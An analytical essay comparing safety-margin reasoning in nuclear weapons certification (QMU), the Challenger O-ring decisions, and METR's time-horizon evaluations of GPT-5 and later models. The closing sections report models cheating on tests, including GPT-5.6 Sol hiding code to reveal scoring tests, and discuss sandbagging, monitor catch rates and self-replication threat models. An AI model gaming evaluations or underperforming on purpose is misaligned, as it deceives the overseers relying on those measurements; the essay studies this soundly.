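Suppose a spark delivers 50 millijoules but might deliver as little as 44, and the fuel needs 20 but might need as much as 24. The margin is 30, the uncertainty is 6 + 4 = 10, and M/U is 3. Whenever M/U is above 1, as it is here, even the weakest credible spark exceeds the highest credible threshold. (Eardley and colleagues subtract U from the margin before dividing, so their ratio here would be 2.) Unlike an HCLPF, M/U has no probability of failure built into its definition.

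The National Research Council's standard example of a gate is that a warhead's first stage must release enough energy to set off the second. A 2003 white paper by the heads of the weapons programmes at Livermore and Los Alamos proposed a watch list of credible failures, with an M and a U for each. For most of the failures that Eardley and colleagues heard about, M/U was between 2 and 10. At least one component had an unsatisfactory ratio, so designers changed that component, accepting a slightly lower ratio for another part. The laboratories can also track a ratio over time. In the National Research Council's example, designers can replace a warhead's gas bottle before ageing reduces M/U too far.

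### What the two reviews found incomplete

Eardley and colleagues called QMU "highly promising" but unfinished. Headquarters staff, managers and designers disagreed about what it was, and designers disagreed among themselves about whether statistics was fundamental to it. The reviewers asked the two design laboratories for a new, authoritative definition. They also wanted a formal process for identifying every gate, because good ratios at the known gates don't protect against a gate that nobody has noticed.

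Worry about unknown failures could be used to reject anything short of new test explosions, so they did not want it to stall the work and suggested counting how often the experts had been wrong. From informal conversations, they estimated that about 24 of nearly 1,200 American nuclear tests, or 2%, had surprised their planners. The rate for stockpile weapons is probably lower, because designers have studied these more carefully and some tests deliberately tried things designers were unsure about. Still, a calculation that gives a warhead a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure should be hard to believe if earlier experts were surprised once in every 50 tests.

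Four years later, the National Research Council judged QMU "sound and valuable" and encouraged the laboratories to use it more. But the laboratories still had not identified all the gates, and had not finished applying the method to some of the gates they had identified. The Council wanted the annual assessment to report M and U for every gate critical to a warhead's performance.

Its main technical criticism was that the laboratories studied uncertainty (U) mostly by varying the inputs to the computer simulations they rely on and seeing how much the results changed. This misses errors in the simulations themselves, which may leave out some of the physics, represent it crudely, or solve the equations inaccurately for lack of computing power. Four adjustable parameters, which the laboratories call knobs, stand in for processes that nobody fully understands, and analysts set them to match past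 tests. When a simulation disagrees with an experiment, analysts may therefore blame the wrong kind of error. It is also unclear how well a simulation that matches old experiments will predict a new one.

Even with good estimates of each error, analysts have to choose how to combine them. In the engine example, adding 6 and 4 gave a U of 10. If the errors are independent, they are unlikely to both be at their worst, so engineers often take the square root of the sum of their squares instead. That gives a U of 7.2 and raises M/U from 3 to 4.2 with no change to the engine. Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz complained in *Rigorous Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification and Certification through Concentration-of-Measure Inequalities* (2008) that analysts often used this rule without justifying it.

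The laboratories also had not agreed on what U meant. Some treated it as a strict bound on the error, while others measured it in standard deviations, and the National Research Council found no common rule on whether to use one or two. *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties* (Diegert, Klenke and colleagues, 2007), a paper from Sandia, pointed out that the difference is large. If U is a strict bound, an M/U ratio just above 1 means the component will essentially always work. If U is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, a ratio of 1 means it will work 84% of the time. Los Alamos and Livermore had proposed M/U as the common measure, but Sandia wanted more experience with the alternatives first.

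### The case for more probabilistic risk assessment

Suppose an analysis finds that a type of device has a 90% chance of working. The National Research Council describes two situations that could produce this figure. In the first, loose manufacturing leaves one in ten devices faulty. In the second, the devices are practically identical, but the designers are unsure of some property of the material, so there is a 90% chance that all of them work and a 10% chance that none do. Using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99% in the first situation, but in the second the chance stays at 90% however many are used.

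A single M/U can't distinguish between these situations, because U includes both variation between devices and ignorance about all of them. PRA can distinguish them with Kaplan and Garrick's approach, which gives a probability for each possible frequency. In the first situation, the frequency is almost certainly 0.9. In the second, there is a 90% probability that it is 1 and a 10% probability that it is 0. The Council recommended that the laboratories look into presenting their results this way. It noted that they had considerable expertise in PRA but made little use of it for QMU.

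Garrick, of Kaplan and Garrick, was a member of the committee. In *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Perspective of QMU*, an appendix that gives his own view rather than the committee's, he argued that the laboratories had more useful data than they realised. People thought nuclear power plants lacked the data for a PRA until engineers began to process the plants' maintenance and operating records systematically. The weapons laboratories had decades of similar experience assembling, dismantling and repairing warheads.

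Garrick would have analysts start from an event that could cause trouble and follow what happens as each safeguard works or fails. Suppose a fire breaks out at a storage site once in 100 years, the sprinklers fail in one fire out of 20, and the weapon's protective container then fails one time in 50. The expected frequency of a damaged weapon is

1/100 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1 in 100,000 per year

M/U, like an HCLPF, would not account for how often fires start. Garrick thought PRA was most useful for such questions about safety, security, storage and delivery, and he expected analyses of the explosion itself to keep using the laboratories' simulations. He also wanted analysts to rank the causes of poor performance and to base their probability distributions on evidence instead of assuming a convenient shape such as the normal curve.

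### What lies beyond U

The sharpest objection to M/U concerns the shape of the distribution. In a talk titled *Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties*, Los Alamos researcher Wallstrom (2011) asked whether QMU really avoids having to choose a distribution. Any method for deciding whether a weapon is reliable requires an assumption about errors larger than U. Passing every gate with M/U above 1 amounts to assuming that such errors never happen. Wallstrom called this the worst possible choice, because thin tails understate the risk and this assumption removes the tail entirely.

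He showed that the rule can fail in either direction. Four gates can all satisfy it even though the system's reliability is only 0.83. This happens if U is two standard deviations of a normal distribution, each margin is barely larger than U, and values that are too high or too low both count as failures. The system then gets through each gate 95.4% of the time, and 0.954⁴ is 0.83.

A system with a reliability of 0.9999 can also fail the rule. Suppose four independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, affect a single gate. Adding two standard deviations for each error gives a U of 8. But independent errors partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation is 2. A margin just under 8 therefore fails the rule, although it is nearly four combined standard deviations wide.

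According to the National Research Council, the laboratories never claimed that a ratio just above 1 was enough, and wanted it to be significantly greater. This deals with the four-gate example, but how much greater the ratio should be still depends on the tail. Let U be two standard deviations and M/U be 2, so the margin is four standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, as in the bridge example, the probability of failure is about 3 in 100,000. Now suppose they follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails, scaled to have the same standard deviation. The probability of falling more than k standard deviations below the mean is

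P = ½ − (1/π) × [arctan k + k/(1 + k²)]

For k = 4, this is about 3 in 1,000. The risk is a hundred times higher, even though M, U and M/U are the same.

Extra margin also lowers the probability of failure much less when the tail is heavy. For large k, the formula is close to 0.21/k³, so doubling the margin cuts the probability only about eightfold. To reach 3 in 100,000, the designers would need a margin of 19 standard deviations and an M/U of more than 9.

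A few tests would not reveal the danger. Even if the heavy-tailed curve is correct, 20 tests have only a 6% chance of producing a result more than four standard deviations below the mean. By the rule of three, it takes about 1,000 trials without a failure to show directly that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. That is roughly the number of underground tests the United States carried out for all its designs combined.

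Lucas and colleagues found a way to connect M/U to a probability without choosing a curve. They redefine U by moving each input across its whole range, recording the largest change this can cause in the result, and combining the changes as the square root of the sum of their squares. The probability of failure is then at most

exp(−2 × (M/U)²)

With M/U = 2, this is about 3 in 10,000. In its simplest form, the result requires an exact model, a known average performance and independent inputs with known ranges. The analyst no longer has to guess the tail of the performance distribution, but must be sure that no input will ever fall outside its range. That may be just as hard to establish for a warhead with poorly understood physics.

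| Meaning of U | Failure probability at M/U = 1 | At M/U = 2 | At M/U = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bound on the error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One standard deviation, normal | 1 in 6 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 740 |
| Two standard deviations, normal | 1 in 44 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Two standard deviations, heavy-tailed t | 1 in 49 | 1 in 320 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Lucas and colleagues' definition | at most 1 in 7 | at most 1 in 3,000 | at most 1 in 66 million |

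When M/U is 1 and U is two standard deviations, the normal and heavy-tailed curves give almost the same probability of failure. They diverge as the margin grows, so the choice of curve matters most for the systems that look safest.

### Using the ratio to set priorities

Defenders of QMU reply that its main purpose is to guide work on the stockpile. A low ratio shows designers where to add margin or reduce uncertainty, as with the component they changed. Eardley and colleagues saw QMU as a management tool and thought statistics should not be its central theme because there were too few tests. They also distinguished reliability, which scientists can calculate, from the confidence the laboratories must give the president, which no number can express.

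PRA cannot remove expert judgement either. Someone has to choose between the normal curve and the heavy-tailed one, usually without enough data to show which is right. Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006), in *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, argued that complex decisions always involve subjective judgement and that analysts should state it openly. They wanted QMU to inform decisions without determining them. But they criticised the ratio for hiding the judgements that go into U, and they regarded QMU as a version of the quantitative risk analysis already used for reactors and nuclear waste.

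The defence is convincing when designers follow one gate over time, because a falling ratio is a warning whatever the shape of the errors, as long as that shape stays about the same. It is weaker when they choose between gates. In the table, a gate with normal errors and a ratio of 2 fails once in 32,000 attempts, while one with heavy-tailed errors and a ratio of 3 fails once in 1,050. A manager who ranked them by M/U would spend money on the first, although the second is 30 times more likely to fail. Eardley and colleagues themselves advised caution in comparing ratios between weapon systems.

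Wallstrom's remedy was to calculate the reliability under many possible distributions. Choosing which ones to include still takes judgement, but a range of failure probabilities from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 1,000 shows a decision maker how much the probability depends on the assumed distribution, which a ratio of 2 does not show.

How much this dispute matters depends on the reliability required. Eardley and colleagues thought a 2% chance of expert error was acceptable for stockpile weapons, because the systems that command and deliver them are less certain than that. By this standard, a single gate with M/U = 2 is good enough under either curve. The dispute becomes critical when the acceptable probability of failure is very small. If it had to be below one in a million, M/U would need to be about 2.4 under the normal curve and about 30 under the heavy-tailed curve.

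The laboratories continued to work on QMU after the Council's evaluation. In a 2010 Sandia presentation, *Quantification of margins and uncertainty for risk-informed decision analysis*, Alvin reported that the use of QMU still varied between laboratories and applications, and suggested that the discipline of PRA could help make the analyses more complete. A 2015 Los Alamos talk, *Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Using Imprecise Probabilities*, discussed methods that give a range for a probability when the evidence does not support a single value. In 2018, Sandia researchers presented *The Need for Credibility Guidance for Analyses Quantifying Margin and Uncertainty*.

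## The space shuttle Challenger's O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked from a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, past a pair of rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known since 1981 that gas sometimes burned the rings. They kept flying because they believed the rings had a wide margin. NASA's managers also estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, but neither the margin nor the estimate had a sound basis.

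### How the joint sealed

Workers at the launch site stacked each booster from four steel segments. At each "field joint" between segments, the bottom rim of one fitted into a slot in the top of the next. Two O-rings, each 0.28 inches (7 mm) thick, closed the gap between the two pieces of steel, and putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986, *The Cause of the Accident*).

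At ignition, gas pressure pushed the putty towards the rings, and the compressed air in between drove the first ring into the gap. This had to happen quickly, ideally within 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, because the same pressure was bending the steel and widening the gap. If the first ring sealed too late, hot gas could blow past and burn it. The second ring was a backup.

Thiokol had calculated that the pressure would close the gap. A test in 1977 showed the gap opening instead, and engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called for a redesign. According to the Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, Marshall's managers accepted in 1982 that the second ring might not seal once the joint had bent. NASA reclassified the joint as having no backup, but managers at NASA and Thiokol kept relying on the second ring.

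### From burned rings to a safety factor

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that jets of gas through holes in the putty could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, and NASA approved the next flight on that basis. In another test, a ring sealed with 0.125 inches cut away.

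Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, told the Commission that the margin was "a factor of two and a half". Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, replied that the reviews before earlier flights had relied on a margin of about 5%. Both were right about the arithmetic, because the answer depended on which erosion and which test they compared:

| Erosion of the first ring | Depth that still sealed in a test | Ratio |
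|---|---|---|
| Worst seen in a field joint, 0.053 in | 0.125 in | 2.4 |
| Predicted maximum, 0.090 in | 0.125 in | 1.4 |
| Predicted maximum, 0.090 in | 0.095 in | 1.06 |
| Worst seen in a nozzle joint, 0.171 in | 0.125 in | 0.7 |

The physicist Richard Feynman attacked an even more generous version in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. On a flight in January 1985, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep. Officials therefore claimed "a safety factor of three".

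Feynman compared this to a bridge. Engineers may design one to hold three times its expected load, to allow for heavier traffic or flaws in the material, but they intend it to carry the expected load without any damage. If a beam cracks one-third of the way through under ordinary traffic, the design has failed, and the uncracked two-thirds is not a safety factor. The O-rings' designers had not intended them to erode at all, so by their own standard the joint had exceeded its limit in 1981. The erosion showed that something was happening in the joint that nobody understood, so nobody could be confident that the next flight would not erode a ring three times as deeply.

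The managers had real measurements from the cut-ring tests, which showed how much rubber could be missing from a ring that was already in place. The tests could not show how much rubber the next flight would burn away, or whether the ring would get into place in time. In the weapons laboratories' terms, managers had a ratio for one gate, the depth of erosion, and had missed another, the speed of sealing. Limits that AI developers set by judgement, such as Anthropic's biological thresholds for Claude, are open to the same objection if nobody understands how the harm would come about.

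In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a booster flown that April. The nozzle joint is at the rear of the booster and is similar to the field joints. Its first ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The second ring had also eroded, but it held. Mulloy explained that the predicted maximum erosion applied only if the first ring sealed. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, suggested to him that this result should also have cast doubt on the analysis of the field joints.

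Mulloy answered that the putty had hidden a faulty ring during the leak check before launch, and that checking at a higher pressure would expose such faults. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings. As NASA raised the pressure, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12% at 50 pounds per square inch to 56% at 100 and 88% at 200.

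Feynman found a similar drift in the shuttle's main engines. The original rule limited an engine to half the time that two sample engines had run without failing. Then turbine blades began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit for blades at 1,375 seconds, which removed the factor of two. Officials argued that a cracked blade was not a failure unless it broke.

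### Why the erosion model did not bound the next flight

The model of erosion began with reasonable physics. Analysts calculated the heat Q that a jet of gas would deliver to the ring. To convert heat into lost rubber, they plotted data from a similar material on logarithmic scales, drew the best straight line through the points, and obtained

erosion = c × Q^0.58

The engineers got the model's exponent from a fit, with no physical theory behind it, and adjusted the other constants until the model agreed with the O-ring erosion seen in flight.

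Under the formula, tripling the erosion would take 3^(1/0.58), or about 6.6 times as much heat. But Feynman pointed out that some of the data points lay at twice the fitted value and others at half. A ring that eroded at twice the fitted rate would need only another factor of 1.5 to reach three times the prediction, which would take about double the heat. Even without extra heat, a ring predicted to lose at most 0.090 inches could lose 0.180, more than any ring had lost in a test and still sealed.

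The heat was uncertain too, because it depended on unpredictable holes that formed in the putty. A ring could also fail by letting gas past before it had eroded through. The model's agreement with earlier flights therefore showed only that its constants fit those flights. The same caution applies to other models fitted to little data, including those that quantify the risk of AI-assisted cyber attacks.

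### A launch outside the flight record

Cold rubber is slow to spring back. In Thiokol's tests in 1985, an O-ring at 100°F (38°C) stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had still not regained contact after ten minutes. The coldest joints on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985, and gas had blown past the first ring in two of them. The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F (−3°C).

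The Commission's *The Contributing Cause of the Accident* describes the teleconference the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F because they had no flight data for colder joints. NASA officials asked one of them, Roger Boisjoly, to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that gas had also blown past rings on a flight at 75°F.

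Thiokol's managers then talked privately and reversed the advice. One of them, Jerry Mason, recalled that a test in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inches missing had been an important point. That test measured tolerance to lost rubber, but the engineers worried that a cold ring would move too slowly. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, said afterwards that they had found themselves trying to prove that the joint would fail, when normally they had to prove it was ready to fly.

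The flight record contained better evidence than anyone presented that night. Managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. The Commission also included the flights without damage. Field joints had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300.

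This calculation slightly overstates the evidence linking cold to O-ring damage, because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the leak-check pressure for the field joints. Six of the 15 flights after that change had damage, and the probability that those six would include all four cold flights by chance is about 1 in 90. Three ground firings at 40 to 49°F were some evidence against the link, since they left the rings undamaged, although the motors lay on their sides and were not set up as they would be in flight.

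The joint that failed was at about 28°F at launch, 25 degrees colder than any joint on an earlier flight. Boisjoly could not have proved that it would fail. Feynman pointed out to him at a hearing that five of the six field joints did not fail.

### Two estimates a thousandfold apart

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman found no calculation behind this figure. In a 1985 document for a study of the danger of launching plutonium power sources, NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They contrasted the numerical probabilities used for unmanned rockets with the "engineering judgment" used for manned ones. Feynman asked why, if NASA relied on engineering judgment, the managers' judgment differed so much from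 their engineers'. He also noticed that the officials cited past success but rejected the record of past rockets as a guide.

The working engineers' estimates were around 1 in 100. Feynman gives no single derivation of this figure, but he shows how one could reach a number of that size. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early flights of new designs might lower the rate to 1 in 50. With specially selected parts and careful inspection, it might fall below 1 in 100, but Feynman thought 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The shuttle had two boosters, so its risk of a booster failure on each flight was about double these rates.

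Feynman made his own estimate for the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half, after engineers had fixed many early faults. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. At roughly 500 seconds a mission, that is a 1 in 500 chance per engine per mission, before counting known faults that remained unsolved.

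Engineers disagreed about how likely the main engines were to fail. Those at Rocketdyne, which built them, estimated 1 in 10,000, those at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman concluded that the overall chance of losing a shuttle was on the order of 1%, and that it was difficult to estimate more accurately.

The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight and Columbia in 2003, a loss rate of about 1 in 68 flights.

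| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | about 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |

The record all but rules out the managers' estimate, but it does not show that 1 in 100 was exactly right. Assuming a constant loss rate, two losses in 135 flights give a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The rate probably was not constant, since NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, and Columbia was lost for a different reason, wing damage from insulating foam.

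Before Challenger, the record of losses could not have settled whether the engineers' or the managers' figure was better. After 24 flights without a loss, the upper bound on the chance of loss was about 12%. A vehicle with a 1 in 100 chance of loss would have had a 79% chance of also completing 24 flights without one. The engineers' figure was better at the time because, unlike the managers', it had a basis that critics could check. They could dispute whether old unmanned rockets resembled the shuttle's boosters, or whether one more engine surprise was a fair guess, and see how the estimate would change.

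### What a sound PRA would have required

Analysts doing a probabilistic risk assessment of the joint would have estimated how often gas reached the first ring, how often it got past, and how often the second ring then failed. NASA already had useful records for the first two steps. The Commission's table of flights before Challenger shows gas getting past the first ring in four field joints, two in January 1985 and two that October. Over the 23 flights whose boosters NASA recovered, that is 0.17 leaks per flight.

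The chance of losing a shuttle could be as low as 1 in 100,000 only if no more than about 1 in 17,000 of these leaks ended in disaster. All four had been harmless, but that record is compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 53% per leak. Even this rough calculation, using only NASA's own records, would have shown that the flights did not support the managers' figure.

The analysts would also have had to treat the two rings' failures as linked, because cold stiffens both rings and bending widens the gap at both. Multiplying the rings' separate failure rates would have understated the risk. The analysts would then have needed to combine a forecast of launch temperatures with a fragility curve for the joint, based on temperature instead of ground shaking. Safety and reliability engineers were best placed to ask for such an analysis, but the Commission's *The Silent Safety Program* found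 that nobody had thought to invite one to the teleconference.

The Commission's investigators later ran the kind of test that could have supplied the curve. They used a small-scale rig with an initial gap of 0.004 inches, the average in the joint that failed. The rings did not seal at 25°F, were marginal at 40 and 50°F, and sealed consistently only at 55°F. With wider gaps, which squeezed the rings less, they usually sealed even at 25°F. Nobody could know the exact gap at launch, because the segments changed shape in the weeks after assembly. A PRA would therefore also have had to include probabilities for different gap sizes and allow for differences between the rig and a full-sized joint.

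NASA could have used the same tests to set a margin. A limit of 55°F for the tightest joints would have rested on a known mechanism: a ring recovers its shape more slowly when it is cold. The forecast was 26°F, so NASA could have used that limit to justify postponing the launch without estimating the probability of failure.

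## METR's margin argument for GPT-5 and the models after it

METR, a non-profit research organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 to find out whether GPT-5, or models developed soon after it, could lead to a catastrophic loss of human control over AI. METR concluded that this was very unlikely, but it did not calculate a probability. It argued that a model would need abilities well beyond those of current systems to cause such a catastrophe, that GPT-5 fell short of that level by a reasonable margin, and that no other evidence undermined the measurements. Unlike NASA's managers, METR gave reasons for its limit and looked for ways its measurements could be wrong.

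The evaluation covered the dangers that a model might automate AI research, replicate itself outside anyone's control, or sabotage work at the company that developed it. In its November 2025 report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR defined automating AI research as making AI researchers more than ten times faster than they would be without AI, or otherwise setting off a rapid "intelligence explosion". A self-replicating model would acquire the resources it needs to run and evade attempts to shut it down. METR left sabotage out of the November report because it had found it hard to decide which kinds to cover.

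### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measured the margin with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it, and the model is usually several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to try them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them automatically. The model then attempts each task, normally six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate. If h is the 50% time horizon, the chance that the model completes a task of length t is

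P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, so k is about 0.83. The curve then gives it a 67% chance on a one-hour task, 26% on an eight-hour task and 8% on a 40-hour task, although METR had very few tasks long enough to check the last figure.

This curve resembles the fragility curve of a nuclear plant, with task length in place of shaking. But engineers rate a plant by the shaking at which failure is still very unlikely, whereas a 50% horizon is the midpoint of the curve, so a model with a horizon well below the limit could still complete some tasks at the limit. Repeated attempts would help the model less than the percentages suggest, because its results on many tasks are consistent. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on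 about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why METR placed the limit well above GPT-5

METR reasoned that a tenfold speed-up in AI research would require models to do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight. If people still spend a fraction r of the original time checking and correcting the model's code, the work can go at most 1/r times faster, however quickly the model writes. With r = 0.15, the maximum speed-up is about 7 times. METR thought detailed review would take more than 10% of the original time in at least some areas, so a model that still needed such review was unlikely to deliver a tenfold speed-up.

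A model trying to replicate itself would have to carry out far more complex operations than those in METR's tests, and do so reliably while police and fraud investigators looked for it.

METR also expected models to do worse in practice than in tests. AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, could solve many hour-long programming problems and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR therefore treated a model's test results as a rough upper bound on its real-world abilities. In the November report, it judged that even a 50% horizon of 20 hours would be too low for either research automation or self-replication, which gave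 a minimum for the limit but did not fix its value.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that METR took its human times from a very small, biased sample of its peers. He thinks we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace workers or endanger people. This is a serious objection to using horizons to predict what AI will achieve, but it weakens METR's safety argument less. The tasks rarely involve other agents, scarce resources or mistakes with harmful consequences, all of which would probably make them harder. A model that falls short on METR's tasks should therefore do even worse at messier work. METR thinks it probably overestimates how long the tasks take experts, because its testers know less about each project than someone who works on it every day.

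### Checking whether the model could do better

A low test score is reassuring only if it reflects what the model can actually do. A model might instead be sandbagging, which means it realises that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging, and it also uncovered many cases of cheating. METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about matters that outsiders could not test.

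METR described these checks in more detail in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval: 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes). METR let the model use up to 32 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. Two other scaffolds (software that connects a model to its tools) seemed to work worse than METR's own.

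The scoring affected the horizon more. Reviewers found seven tasks that were faulty or ambiguous, and leaving them out raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. They also found that the model had cheated in 14 of 385 runs. METR had scored these runs as failures, and treating them as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Both changes together gave 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper bound of 17.4 hours.

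Sandbagging was harder to rule out because METR expected the model to recognise its tests easily. Reviewers examined 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning, using an AI monitor on 51 of them. The monitor flagged seven, all of them false alarms. In earlier work, it had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. Adjusting the rule of three for the examples the monitor would miss gives an upper bound of 3/(51 × 0.79), so about 7% of such runs could still have contained sandbagging. This also assumes that a model planning to underperform would reveal the plan in its reasoning.

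METR ran few direct tests near the limit. It asked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of that model to build a text adventure game and a program for choosing when and where to stargaze, projects that METR thought would each take a programmer more than 20 hours. All five attempts at each project failed, as GPT-5's had. But a model with a 45% chance of completing a project would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time.

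The margin therefore depended on both METR's tests and the honesty of OpenAI's answers to the checklist. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically and knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR did not verify these statements, and its agreement with OpenAI gave the company the right to review and approve the report.

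### How much time the margin gives

AI time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so a model's margin also indicates how long its successors will take to reach the limit. If horizons double every D months, a developer whose model has a horizon of h will reach a limit L after

time left = D × log₂(L/h)

Take a limit of 40 hours, an ordinary working week and twice the level that METR judged too low to be dangerous. This is 17.5 times GPT-5's horizon, or 4.1 doublings. METR's original research found that horizons doubled about every seven months over the long run and about every four months more recently. Its January 2026 update, METR (2026), put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Starting from GPT-5, the margin in months is:

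| Limit | Doublings left | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 3.1 | 22 | 13 | 9 |
| 40 hours | 4.1 | 29 | 17 | 12 |
| 80 hours | 5.1 | 36 | 21 | 15 |

Doubling the limit from 40 to 80 hours adds only three to seven months. The growth rate matters more, since the time to reach a 40-hour limit differs by 17 months between the slowest and fastest rates. Measurement error also affects the margin. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's true horizon was 5 hours 15 minutes instead of 2 hours 42 minutes, it was almost one doubling closer to the limit.

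A bridge's safety margin can last for decades if its traffic stays the same and engineers maintain the bridge. METR's argument for GPT-5 would stop holding as developers built more capable models, even if every measurement was right. At the fastest of these rates, models would reach a time horizon of 40 hours in August 2026.

### The forecast and the end of the scale

METR's conclusion about GPT-5 also applied to later models, as long as they improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3, an earlier OpenAI model. METR later recognised that this was circular, because nobody could tell whether the conclusion applied to a new model without first measuring that model's capabilities. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR instead made a forecast for the next six months.

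METR resampled its data many times, and from each sample estimated the model's horizon and how fast horizons were growing across OpenAI's models. It then projected each estimate forward from 60 days before the release, in case OpenAI had been using a similarly capable model internally. Only 2.5% of the projections exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most reasonable variations of the method would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and concluded that the risk from OpenAI's models over the period was very low. The forecast assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or jump in computing power.

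GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was on trend, but other models soon approached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the upper limit of its abilities.

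METR had tried to prevent this in January by expanding its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increasing the number that took at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With so few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis began to affect the results more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had reduced its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and those for older models by less. In May, it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

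An Anthropic model had therefore passed 13 hours, METR's worst-case projection for OpenAI, within about a month of the projected date. This shows that a worst case for one company did not cover the whole industry, though it does not refute the forecast about OpenAI, and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. A more basic problem was that the tests stopped being reliable at 16 hours, while the danger limit lay above 20, which METR had judged too low to be dangerous. The tests could show that a model was well below the limit, but not how close it was once it had passed 16 hours.

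### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended on how METR treated the model's cheating. The model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

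METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, its usual practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The choice between failure and success changed Sol's horizon by more than four and a half doublings, compared with half a doubling for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

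The usual practice is the easiest to defend as a measure of honest work, but it can understate ability because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

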